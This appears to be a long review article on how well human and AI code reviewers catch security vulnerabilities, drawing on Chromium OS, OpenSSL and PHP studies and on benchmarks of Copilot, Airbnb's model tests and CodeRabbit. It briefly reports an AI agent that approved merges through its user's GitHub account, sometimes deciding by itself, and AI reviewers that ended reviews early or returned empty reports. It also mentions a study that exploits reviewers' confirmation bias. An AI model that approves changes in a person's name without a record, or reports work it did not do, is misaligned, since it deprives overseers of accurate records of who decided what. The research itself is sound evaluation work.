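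Developers who do think about security don't all notice the same problems. In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, Rauf, Lopez and colleagues (2022) had 124 freelancers review two pieces of code containing eight vulnerabilities in total. They asked open-ended questions, such as how the code could be improved, without mentioning security. Scores were low overall, and participants varied in which problems they noticed and how they justified their suggestions. The researchers had also tried to make some participants think of themselves as members of a developer community, to see whether this would make them more careful. The attempt had no measurable effect on their reviews, but it also didn't change how they saw themselves, so the idea remains untested.

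### How far the results apply to daily work

Attention clearly matters as well as skill. Reviewers in the registration experiment received the security instruction at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the large gap between the groups. The exact detection rates are much less certain, because these experiments differ from real work in ways that could raise or lower the rates.

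The participants didn't know the code. A developer who has worked on a program for years might know that passwords must never reach its logs, or that a particular function expects a positive number. Participants also faced no consequences if they approved a dangerous change, while a reviewer at work might have to deal with the resulting attack. Both differences suggest that people do better at work than in these tests.

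Other differences suggest that reviewers may catch fewer flaws in practice than in the experiments. The two experiments by Braz and colleagues used short, self-contained changes, with everything needed to find the flaws on the screen. Larger changes are harder to review, and flaws that depend on distant files require searching, which the participants never had to do. The researchers also asked people in the registration experiment to take the task as seriously as possible, and excluded those who showed little sign of having done so. In ordinary work, a tired developer with several more changes to review may read less carefully.

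Of the 522 people who opened the registration experiment, 357 left before finishing, and those who stayed were probably more interested in code review than the average developer. Dropout could also have distorted the comparison between groups if it was more common in one group than another, although Braz and colleagues found no significant differences in experience among those who finished.

Finally, each participant reviewed only one change. A request to consider security may become less effective after many reviews, and a one-off experiment can't detect that. Records of real projects, such as the Chromium OS reviews in the next section, cover developers who regularly review code they know, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws those developers missed.

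## Records of human review in real projects

Open-source projects often keep their code reviews online for years, so researchers can look up what reviewers wrote about a change and whether anyone later found a vulnerability in it. But researchers have to work out afterwards which changes contained a flaw, because nobody planted the flaws as they would in an experiment.

### Which flaws Chromium OS reviewers caught

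In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must get every change reviewed. They used a case-control design, a method common in medicine for studying rare diseases, to compare reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that let one through.

To find reviews that had caught security problems, the researchers searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing any of 105 keywords, such as "overflow", "attack" and "permission". They read the 7,572 matching comments and kept the 516 reviews that met three conditions: the reviewer had pointed out a possible vulnerability, the researchers agreed after reading the code, and the code's author had either admitted the problem ("Good catch") or made the recommended change.

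To find reviews that had missed security flaws, the researchers started with 239 flaws that the project had fixed. A program identified the earlier change that had last edited each line a fix altered or deleted. Many security fixes only add a check, which leaves no old line to trace, so for those the program used the lines just before and after the new code. The researchers corrected the results by hand and identified 374 changes that had contributed to a flaw, along with the reviews that approved them.

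This tracing is least reliable for flaws caused by a missing check. If one developer forgot a check and another later tidied the neighbouring line, the program could wrongly attribute the flaw to the second developer. The manual inspection should have removed some of these errors.

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
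| Poor coordination between tasks that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty or missing access control | 8 | 58 |
| Faulty or missing validation of input | 9 | 72 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines. For example, anyone who knows that `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available can object to it on sight. Reviewers mostly missed flaws they could find only by running the code or understanding more of the program. The invoice change belongs in the access-control row. If other projects have the same pattern, an AI reviewer that is good at spotting dangerous functions would mostly repeat what people already do, while one that traces access checks across files could add much more.

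The 516 catches in the table make up 58% of the sample, but this isn't recall, because the share depends on how many catches and misses the researchers managed to find. A case-control study is better suited to comparing odds. The odds of a catch were about 129 times as high for unreleased resources (71 to 4) as for access control (8 to 58).

Even this comparison is fair only if the search was equally good at finding both kinds of catch, and it probably wasn't. The keywords include the names of several dangerous functions but not "validate" or "sanitise", so the search could miss an input flaw that a reviewer caught by writing "validate this first". This explanation is less convincing for access control, because "permission" and "privilege" are on the list. The search would also have to be 129 times better at finding one kind than the other to explain the whole difference.

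The catches and misses also met different standards. A dangerous function could count as a catch even if no attacker could have exploited it, while every miss had led to a security fix. Some dangerous functions may therefore have got past reviewers despite the zero in the first row.

### What the successful reviews had in common

Paul and colleagues then built a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a catch varied with each property of a review, with the others held constant. Given a random catch and a random miss from the sample, the model gave the catch higher odds 91% of the time.

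The best predictor was the number of directories (folders) that a change touched. Each extra directory multiplied the odds of a catch by 0.76. If a change started with a 50% chance in this sample, one extra directory would lower it to 43%, and four to about 25%, assuming the effect compounds evenly. Changes that touched more directories also tended to have more files and more edited lines. The researchers kept only one of these measures in the model, so the effect could come from the size of a change as well as its spread.

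Reviewers who had done more past reviews were less likely to catch a flaw. The odds ratio was 0.99 per past review, which would reduce the odds by roughly 40% to 80% over 100 reviews, depending on how the figure was rounded. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that spotting vulnerabilities takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Another possibility is that busy reviewers receive the hardest changes. But familiarity with the specific file seemed to help, since reviewers who had done a larger share of its past reviews were more likely to catch a flaw.

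Longer reviews were slightly more likely to catch vulnerabilities, with an odds ratio of 1.01 per unit of time. But review time here runs from the start of a review to its end, including nights and weekends, so it doesn't measure time spent reading. Finding a vulnerability also lengthens the review because the code's author has to fix it, so this result can't show that slower reading finds more vulnerabilities.

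When the change was a bug fix, the odds that reviewers caught the problem were 4.55 times as high, perhaps because the label put them on alert, much as the security instruction did in the registration experiment. The number of reviewers made no measurable difference to those odds. Teams may assign more people to riskier changes, which could hide the benefit of a second reviewer, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every extra reviewer, including an AI one, helps.

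### Concerns that reviewers raise but nobody fixes

The escape formula assumed that a correct flag stops a vulnerable change. The Chromium OS study can't test this assumption, because it counted a flag as a catch only if the change's author accepted it.

In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues followed security concerns from the first comment to the outcome in two projects: OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic, and the programming language PHP. From 135,560 review comments, they selected those whose wording most resembled standard descriptions of security weaknesses, read 6,146 of them and identified 311 separate concerns.

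OpenSSL and PHP reviewers often raised problems with authentication, cryptography and random numbers. They rarely raised the two most common sources of known vulnerabilities, memory buffer errors and poor resource management. Buffer errors caused 21% of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities and 29% of PHP's, and resource management caused another 21% and 17%. Only 4% of OpenSSL reviewers' concerns and 9% of PHP reviewers' concerns fell into these two categories. Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, was a buffer error.

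This suggests that reviewers miss many memory errors, although Chromium OS reviewers caught 42 of the 58 buffer errors in that sample. The studies measure different things. Charoenwet and colleagues compared the problems reviewers discuss with the problems people find later, and people may find memory errors unusually often because automated tests are good at triggering them. The Chromium OS reviewers were very bad at catching one kind of memory error, the use of memory after its release.

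Reviewers usually describe a mistake in the code without mentioning an attack. In a random sample of 800 comments, Charoenwet and colleagues found 151 that mentioned a coding weakness but only 6 that explicitly mentioned a vulnerability. Keywords from earlier studies, including the Chromium OS one, picked out about one in five of the 151. Keyword searches also return many irrelevant comments. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), a study of four OpenStack and Qt projects, only 614 of 20,995 matches concerned security.

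Here is what happened to the concerns in OpenSSL and PHP, leaving out two PHP concerns that the researchers couldn't follow:

| Outcome | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed in the same pull request | 70 | 45 |
| Fix attempted but not accepted | 8 | 3 |
| Fix promised in a separate change | 20 | 22 |
| Discussion never resolved | 36 | 22 |
| Concern turned out to be mistaken | 25 | 10 |
| Accepted as a design choice | 24 | 8 |
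| No response | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 188 | 121 |

Developers immediately fixed 115 of the 309 concerns (37%). The other 63% didn't all become vulnerabilities, because some concerns were wrong and some pull requests were never merged. The worrying cases are the 23 concerns (7%) that were still unresolved when the change was merged. In one, a reviewer questioned how OpenSSL checked certificates. The other developers agreed the concern was valid but disagreed on how to fix it, and someone eventually merged the change unchanged.

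Another 23 concerns were about changes that developers merged after agreeing to fix the problem later. The researchers couldn't confirm that all of these fixes were made. These two groups made up about 15% of concerns. If the same share of correct flags failed to stop a change, a reviewer with 50% recall would stop only 42.5% of vulnerable changes. An AI reviewer that can only comment has the same weakness, because somebody still has to act on what it finds.

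### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

Developers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The advice comes from a 2006 study at Cisco by Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco was using. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews over ten months. The developers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in reviews of more than 200 lines.

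Defects found per thousand lines is a poor measure of how well someone reviews. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour-long review has found 75 per thousand lines if the change is 200 lines long, but only 15 per thousand if it is 1,000 lines long. The Cisco results may partly reflect this arithmetic. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a mikeconley.ca blog post on the full study, notes that reviewers found roughly the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the review. This supports giving reviewers more time for larger changes, but it doesn't show that 400 lines is a natural limit.

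The study had other weaknesses. The researchers counted defects in a sample of only 300 reviews, 61% of which found none. They defined a defect as any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so the results aren't specific to vulnerabilities. They also didn't assign changes of different sizes at random. The speed limit has a further problem, because reviewers have to stop and describe each defect they find, so slow reviews could find more defects even if reading slowly doesn't help. SmartBear has used the study to promote its review tool, which gives it an interest in the results.

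Later research supports the concern about large changes but not the specific limit. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by 60%. Reviewers also seem to pay less attention as they move through the files. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a five-file change containing two planted bugs. Rahman and colleagues report that participants were more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

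But small changes weren't the safest in Rahman and colleagues' data. The rate of later bugs was over 60% for changes to two or three files, 35% for changes to ten files, and over 59% for changes to more than 20. These rates depend on a very rough measure. The researchers assumed that a file had a bug if the next pull request to touch it included a fix to that file, which they recognised from words such as "fix" or "error" in the description. By this measure, 57% of all files had a bug. A small change might also need a "fix" soon afterwards because it was the first part of unfinished work.

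Keeping changes small isn't enough to catch vulnerabilities either. The changes in the experiments by Braz and colleagues were well within the Cisco limit, yet most people who reviewed the code with the unchecked quantity missed the problem. Splitting a large change could also put a check and the code that depends on it in different reviews.

### Approvals without comment

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without examining it closely enough to judge it. The reviewer may write only "LGTM" (looks good to me), or nothing at all. Researchers can count these approvals but can't directly observe how carefully anyone read the code.

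*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had asked its engineers to double their output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without writing a comment stayed at about half. These silent approvals therefore rose from a little over half to about 70% of the pull requests that a person reviewed.

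The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but silently approved roughly twice as many changes. Workload is a likely cause, because the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about security, because a vulnerability that nobody has noticed wouldn't lead anyone to undo a change.

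Figures from public projects depend heavily on the sample and on what counts as a review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that about 14% of merged pull requests by human authors on GitHub had no human review. But Rahman and colleagues found a reviewer on only 43% of the 939,011 merged pull requests they started with, which came from 182 projects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covered only comments on files of project instructions for AI coding agents, and found that 18.9% of the comments by people were sign-offs like "LGTM".

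A reviewer who silently approves a change may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or discussed it with the author in person. In the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 changes were vulnerable, a perfect reviewer who commented only on vulnerabilities would silently approve the other 980, so a team with excellent security review could have a very high share of silent approvals.

Comments don't prove that someone looked for vulnerabilities. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers were slightly less likely to catch a vulnerability when a file had more comments. Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Difficult files probably get more comments and have more bugs, so these results don't show that commenting does harm. But reviewers can discuss naming or structure at length without noticing that an ownership check is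 missing.

In extreme cases, timing can help show whether a reviewer read a change. Someone who approves an unfamiliar 900-line change after 30 seconds can't have read it all. A change that waits two days for approval may have had no more attention, because the reviewer could have opened it for just 30 seconds at the end.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a person made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a financial software startup where Manji was the technical lead. There, 71 of 263 merges into the main code between October 3 and 16 relied only on approvals that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded them as ordinary approvals by Manji. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and the agent passed it on, and sometimes the agent had decided by itself. Manji kept no record of which were which, so even Manji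 couldn't tell them apart afterwards.

### Flaws that nobody has found

A review that missed a vulnerability looks successful until someone discovers the flaw. The 374 misses at Chromium OS include only those that someone later found and fixed. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 vulnerabilities and people later discover 10 of the remaining 40. Recall calculated from the records would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, when true recall is 60%.

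The error could also vary between types of flaw. A missing ownership check doesn't make a program crash, so it may go unnoticed for years, and reviewers may miss even more access-control flaws than the Chromium OS figures suggest. Flaws that depend on the timing of two tasks can be hard to reproduce. Reviewers caught 73 of these in the Chromium OS sample and missed only 10, but they may have missed others that nobody has found yet. Recent changes are harder to judge than old ones because people have had less time to find their flaws. Waiting longer would add some of these flaws to the count, but researchers would still not know how many were left.

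## Tests of AI reviewers on known vulnerabilities

Researchers measure an AI reviewer's recall by giving it code with known flaws, without disclosing them, and counting how many it reports. Scores range from almost zero to about 80%. Rapid improvement in the models explains part of this range, but scores also depend heavily on where the researchers got the flaws.

### How a recall test works

The hidden list serves as the answer key, and for each flaw on it, a person or another AI model decides whether any of the reviewer's comments describes that flaw. This can be difficult. Suppose the list includes the missing ownership check in the invoice code, and the reviewer warns on the same line that the invoice might not exist. A program that only compares line numbers would count the flaw as found, although the comment describes a different problem.

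The flaws in the answer key can come from programs made vulnerable on purpose, often to teach security. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) uses 26 such Python programs, with 676 labelled vulnerabilities and 120 labelled traps, which are pieces of code that look vulnerable but are safe. A tool that flags everything therefore loses some points. Teaching programs are convenient for testing because their flaws are well documented, but this also means that descriptions of those flaws may be in a model's training data. A program written to contain as many classic mistakes as possible also doesn't look much like an ordinary change at a company.

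Other tests use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. That key leaves out anything the reviewers missed, so these tests can't measure what an AI reviewer would add to a human review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from bugs reported in open-source projects and tracing each one to the pull request that introduced it. It keeps 584 bugs that a reviewer could have detected. The best AI reviewers found about a third of them, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The set includes bugs of all kinds, so these figures don't measure recall on vulnerabilities specifically.

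It also matters who wrote a test's answer key. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) discloses that its key builds partly on data released by two companies whose review tools it tests. This problem is common, because the people with the most data on AI reviewers tend to sell them, but *CodeReviewBench* is unusual in being open about it. Few tests run the code to check whether a reported problem is real. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 104 papers, lists this among the main gaps.

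### GitHub Copilot in early 2025

The worst result comes from an early version of Copilot code review, which was in public preview in February 2025. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) put seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code, containing hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, into pull requests and let Copilot review them automatically.

| Code under review | Files reviewed | Comments on the first review |
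|---|---:|---|
| Allsafe (mobile apps) | 117 of 123 | 4, none about a vulnerability |
| WebGoat (web application) | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1, about a typo |
| Wireshark (network analysis program) | 878 of 898 | None |
| dvws-node (web service) | 46 of 50 | None |
| Cross-site scripting example | 6 of 9 | None |
| SQL injection example | 4 of 9 | 2, about spelling |
| Insecure cookie example | 7 of 11 | 2, about spelling |

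Two of these pull requests had around a thousand files each, which no team would expect a colleague to review in one go, so Copilot's lack of comments on them is weak evidence of how it would handle a 20-line change. But it did no better on the three small examples, each built around a single well-known type of flaw.

Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot to review some of the code a second time. On dvws-node, it made no comments in the first review and seven in the second. Some of the seven concerned password fields and sanitizing user input, but none named a vulnerability. A developer who ran the review only once could not have known that a second run would produce different results.

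Some of the failure was due to the product rather than the model behind it. Copilot skipped the file that declares a mobile app's permissions because it didn't support the file's language. When given the same file and asked for a review, Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in it.

The Amro and Alalfi paper appeared in conference proceedings in May 2026, after GitHub had switched Copilot to the agent-based design that can fetch other code from the project. According to GitHub (2025), a preview in late 2025 also let teams add CodeQL, which searches for known vulnerability patterns. The test is therefore a poor guide to what Copilot catches now. It still shows how a review can mislead a developer, because Copilot reported that it had reviewed 878 of Wireshark's 898 files and had no comments.

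### Flaws that scanners had already found

A study in *Empirical Software Engineering* had much better results. The researchers took 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. They ran several static scanners, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, and checked the warnings by hand. This confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. They then asked language models to find and repair these vulnerabilities.

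*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a summary on a Springer Nature site, reports a combined rate for detection and repair of 75–80% in September 2025. GPT-4o scored about 50% in October 2024. Of the 56 flaws, GPT-4.1 detected 46, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45, and GPT-5 detected 44. With so few flaws, the margin of error on each score is about 10 percentage points, so the three newer models are effectively tied, but the improvement over the year is too large to be due to chance.

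Every vulnerability in the answer key was one that a scanner could find. Scanners are good at finding dangerous functions but bad at finding access-control flaws, such as a user being able to see someone else's invoice, so the key contains few access-control flaws, if any. A team that already runs those scanners would gain nothing from an AI reviewer on these 56 flaws, even if the AI caught them all. The result is evidence that models have become much better at recognising insecure code, but it doesn't measure how many more vulnerabilities a team would stop by using an AI reviewer.

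The models were also fairly prone to false positives. One file contained only a harmless line that wrote a message to an error log, and the models reported several possible types of vulnerability in it.

### Vulnerabilities that reached Airbnb's live code

In a November 2026 study, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri came closest to testing whether AI review adds oversight. They used vulnerabilities that had reached Airbnb's production code. These were found by outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, security firms that Airbnb pays to attack its systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. Because the code is private, the answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data.

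To test the review of changes, the researchers needed to know which pull request had introduced each vulnerability. An AI tool read the later fix and searched the project's history for likely candidates, and one of the researchers confirmed each match by hand. This produced 40 cases. They left out vulnerabilities created by more than one change, such as when one pull request adds dangerous code that is switched off and a later one switches it on. Reviewers who see one change at a time would probably do badly on these, so the test may slightly overstate their performance.

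In the second test, an audit, the models received code from 49 cases as it stood just before a vulnerability was fixed. A language model had checked each case against the vulnerability report to confirm that the flaw was visible before the fix and gone afterwards. The researchers dropped the unclear cases, which may have removed some of the hardest flaws.

In both tests the reviewing model could open files, list folders and search for file names, but it couldn't run the program and wasn't told whether the code contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 then judged whether fixing the reported problems would have largely removed the known vulnerability.

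| Model | Found in the change that introduced it (40 cases) | Found in an audit (49 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the only difference the researchers treat as established is GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on changes.

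GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet is especially uncertain. The judge model gave no clear verdict on 7 of Sonnet's 40 reviews and 1 of GPT-5.5's, and those reviews didn't count as finding the vulnerability. If they all had, Sonnet would have scored 50% and GPT-5.5 55%. The judge was also one of the models being tested, and the researchers haven't measured whether it favoured its own findings or how often people would agree with its verdicts.

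The first column is valuable because all 40 changes had been merged, so the vulnerabilities had got past whatever checks Airbnb applied at the time. The scores therefore roughly estimate the share of escaped vulnerabilities that an AI reviewer would have caught, without requiring a guess about the correlation between human and AI misses.

In the earlier example, a person reviewing alone let 70 of 100 vulnerabilities through. If an AI reviewer caught 52.5% of those 70, about 33 would still get through, compared with about 58 at Opus 4.7's rate. These estimates assume that the person reviews as carefully as before and that somebody acts on every correct comment. They also assume that the vulnerabilities Airbnb knows about resemble the ones it hasn't found, which is doubtful because outside researchers and hired attackers look for some kinds of flaw much more than others.

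The study didn't measure precision because the researchers couldn't tell whether a finding that matched no known vulnerability was a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had reported. It therefore doesn't show how many wrong comments developers would have to read to get the 52.5% result.

### What the models were told to do

The prompt for reviewing changes, which Airbnb also uses in production, limits the model to security problems that the change newly introduces and lists kinds of findings to leave out. The much more demanding audit prompt tells the model to map every point where outside input enters the program, follow that input to dangerous operations, and verify that each entry point has a working access check. It also includes worked examples of vulnerabilities that are common at Airbnb.

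Both prompts included the 0.7 confidence floor described earlier, so the floor can't explain by itself why all three models scored higher on audits.

The audit prompt also gave the model a list of files to start from, which the paper describes in one place as modified files. This seems to mean the files that the later fix changed. If so, the model had a strong hint about where to look, which made the task easier than searching a large codebase without one. The two columns also cover different sets of cases, so Sonnet's increase from 32.5% to 71.4% can't be attributed to a single cause.

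The researchers tried to improve the prompts by having GPT-5.5 read the failed reviews and suggest changes. On pull requests, GPT-5.5's score rose by two cases, Sonnet's fell by one and Opus's stayed the same. The researchers tested the new prompts on the same cases used to revise them, so even the small gain may not carry over to other code.

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that several older models detected fewer vulnerabilities when told that the code was free of bugs.

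### Reviews that stopped early

The researchers recorded every file the models opened, which shows how much work went into each review. When reviewing changes, Sonnet made an average of 25.3 requests to open, list or search for files, GPT-5.5 made 11.2, and Opus made 5.8. All three made roughly two to three times as many during audits.

Opus often investigated very little. In the 12 reviews mentioned earlier where it opened no files, it apparently decided from the diff alone that the change was harmless. It made fewer than five requests in 21 of the 31 reviews that the researchers analysed as misses. In audits, such early stops made up at most 7% of each model's misses.

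The reviews in which Opus opened nothing were mostly of small changes, such as a single altered parameter, a new feature switch, an added dependency or an edit to a configuration file. These changes look less in need of investigation than a large diff, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri point out that access-control flaws often enter a program through them. The invoice change, which shortened one line, would fit this pattern well.

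This failure may be easier to fix than a lack of ability. Opus found twice the share of vulnerabilities when the audit prompt forced it to explore, so a team could try requiring the reviewer to read the surrounding code before returning an empty report. The study didn't test this requirement on pull requests, and reading more isn't enough on its own, since Sonnet opened far more files than GPT-5.5 when reviewing changes but found fewer vulnerabilities.

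### Two ways to see a flaw and miss it

To find out why, the researchers compared cases that GPT-5.5 caught and Sonnet missed. In some, Sonnet identified potentially dangerous code, found a protection nearby, and treated the code as protected. For example, it might find an access check in a neighbouring function without confirming that the function under review had one too. People make the same mistake when they assume that the server, or another team, has already checked.

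In other cases, Sonnet detected something odd but treated it as a matter of style. For example, when both models reviewed code that let callers bypass an access check, Sonnet called it an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 identified that anyone could use it, without logging in, to perform a privileged action on behalf of any user.

It seems right to count this as a miss, because a comment that code is unconventional gives a developer little reason to block the merge. But a judge that looks for security language might also reject comments that would have led a developer to fix the problem, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have lowered Sonnet's score. The next section covers the separate question of whether a reviewer that objects to a vulnerable change has understood why it is vulnerable.

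All three models consistently missed flaws in business rules, such as who may do what and in which order, and flaws that let an attacker use up a system's resources. They missed outdated components with published vulnerabilities because they had no database to look them up in. They also missed leaks of data that was confidential only under Airbnb's own rules, and flaws in which user input passes through several services before it does any harm. A second reviewer running one of the other two models wouldn't have helped with any of these.

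The results come from one company's code, and each test was run once, on models that already have successors. The newer models would probably do better on Airbnb's cases, given how much detection improved between 2024 and 2025. The size of the improvement is harder to guess because some of the misses came from instructions and missing information that a stronger model would face too.

### Reviewing a change and auditing a repository

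News about AI finding vulnerabilities usually concerns whole-repository audits. In October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and about 70% of websites run on PHP. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

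Both flaws involve how PHP handles failures. In one, a request that hits PHP's memory limit at a particular moment leaves behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treats as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. To catch either flaw, a reviewer looking at a change to one part of PHP would have had to imagine a failure at a particular moment in another part. Both flaws closely resemble the use-after-release errors that Chromium OS reviewers nearly always missed.

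*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but people had noticed part of it before the AI did. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024, while fixing something a human audit had found. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit the flaw but found no concrete way to do so. Every possible fix had drawbacks, and work on one stalled repeatedly over many months.

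On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP. On August 11 it reported a working attack with the same root cause, which OpenAI independently reported that day. Fixing the root cause then became the foundation's top priority. For this flaw, the AI-assisted work mainly added proof that the danger was real.

Instructions like Airbnb's discourage AI reviewers from reporting theoretical findings on pull requests. In 2024 the memory-limit flaw was a theoretical issue with no known attack, so a reviewer with those instructions might have recognised it but not reported it.

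The PHP case doesn't provide a recall figure for audits, because nobody knows how many other flaws the audits missed. The same models also might not have caught the flaws in the original pull requests. An auditor can spend days on a suspicion, build an attack and test it. According to Pogorelec, a Copilot review takes a median of about four minutes at the two cheaper levels of effort and 12 minutes at the highest, and costs between $0.19 and $7.90.

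False alarms are also more tolerable in audits, provided that someone has time to sort through them. In a study of networking software that Pogorelec also describes, the security company Forescout confirmed 99 of 312 candidate vulnerabilities. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking took about 80, or roughly 48 minutes of checking for each confirmed vulnerability. Security specialists may find that worthwhile, but a developer waiting to merge a small change would not. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP Foundation's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

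Reviewing a change has some advantages over an audit. The vulnerability isn't live yet, and the author is around to answer questions. The diff can also contain evidence that later disappears. A reviewer of the invoice change can see that the old line searched only the customer's own invoices, while someone who audits the code a year later sees only the new line and has to work out that a check is missing.

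## Whether AI reviewers block a change for the right reason

An AI reviewer can block a vulnerable change over a different problem and miss the vulnerability. If the author fixes only that problem, the change may pass its next review with the vulnerability still in it. A test that only counts blocks would record the first review as a success.

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored an AI reviewer's verdict separately from its diagnosis, the flaw it gives as the reason. They tested CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub. It blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but named the real vulnerability in only 16 of them.

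### A block over the wrong problem

One of the 31 changes came from a platform for automated workflows, where an AI agent can pause until a person approves its next step. The platform saves the paused run as a checkpoint. The pull request added a way to resume a run, roughly like this:

```python
check_access(user, url.project)
checkpoint = checkpoints.find(request.run_id)
```

The first line checks that the user may access the project named in the web address. The second line uses the run identifier, which arrives separately, to search for the matching checkpoint across all projects. A user of one project who had obtained the identifier of another project's run could therefore resume that run, read its saved conversation and make the approval decision. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by carrying out the attack on a working copy of the platform.

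CodeRabbit blocked the pull request because of how the web page handled a secret, but fixing that would still have left every project's runs exposed. The exposure came from a lookup that ignored projects. That lookup was in older code that the pull request didn't change, so the diff alone couldn't show the fault.

### Scoring the verdict and the diagnosis

Chen and colleagues give each review of a vulnerable change four scores, each either 0 or 1.

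| Score | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| V (verdict) | The reviewer blocks the change |
| I (identification) | The review names the affected behaviour, the missing or broken safeguard, and the consequence |
| E (evidence) | I is 1, and the review supports its diagnosis with correct facts and code locations |
| A (attributable block) | V, I and E are all 1, written A = V ∧ I ∧ E |

CodeRabbit's review of the run identifier scores 1 for V and 0 for everything else. A comment such as "authorization issue" would score 0 for I because it doesn't identify what to fix. To score 1 for I, the review would have to explain that a user can supply an identifier from another project and reach that project's run. To score 1 for E, it would also have to point to where the identifier enters, the unrestricted lookup, and evidence in the code that the lookup should be restricted.

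A review can also score 1 for I and 0 for V if it describes the vulnerability in a comment but doesn't block the change.

The researchers specified the target flaw and the acceptable descriptions of it before grading any reviews. Two language models then proposed scores for I and E without seeing which system had written the review. Two people settled the models' disagreements together and spot-checked some of their agreements. Because they didn't check every agreement, a mistake made by both models could go uncorrected. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which an outdated code comment misled both the model explaining a vulnerability and the model judging that explanation.

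CodeRabbit's verdicts also involve some interpretation. The researchers counted any security finding that it labelled Critical or Major as a block.

### Where the test changes came from

The test set, MalPR-Bench, contains 89 vulnerable changes and 50 sound ones from 44 projects.

| Source | Vulnerable | Sound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incomplete security fixes, used to develop PRGuard | 14 | 0 |
| Other incomplete security fixes | 19 | 6 |
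| Security patches with one check left out | 7 | 7 |
| Changes that remove a check added by a security patch | 37 | 37 |
| Vulnerabilities that PRGuard found in real projects | 12 | 0 |

PRGuard is the researchers' own AI reviewer. An incomplete fix is one where developers closed one route to a vulnerability but left a related route open until a later patch. The reviewer receives the code as it stood between the two patches.

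The two groups based on security patches come from the 44 advisories that met the researchers' criteria, out of 3,688 published in 2025. The sound counterpart is the complete patch, so a reviewer that blocks everything that looks security-related would wrongly block the sound changes too.

The paper calls the vulnerable changes "malicious" because a reviewer should be prepared for a hostile author, but the changes mostly come from ordinary developers' mistakes or from patches that the researchers altered. An altered patch is probably easier to review than a real change, because the diff centres on the security-relevant code.

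### CodeRabbit and PRGuard on the same 31 changes

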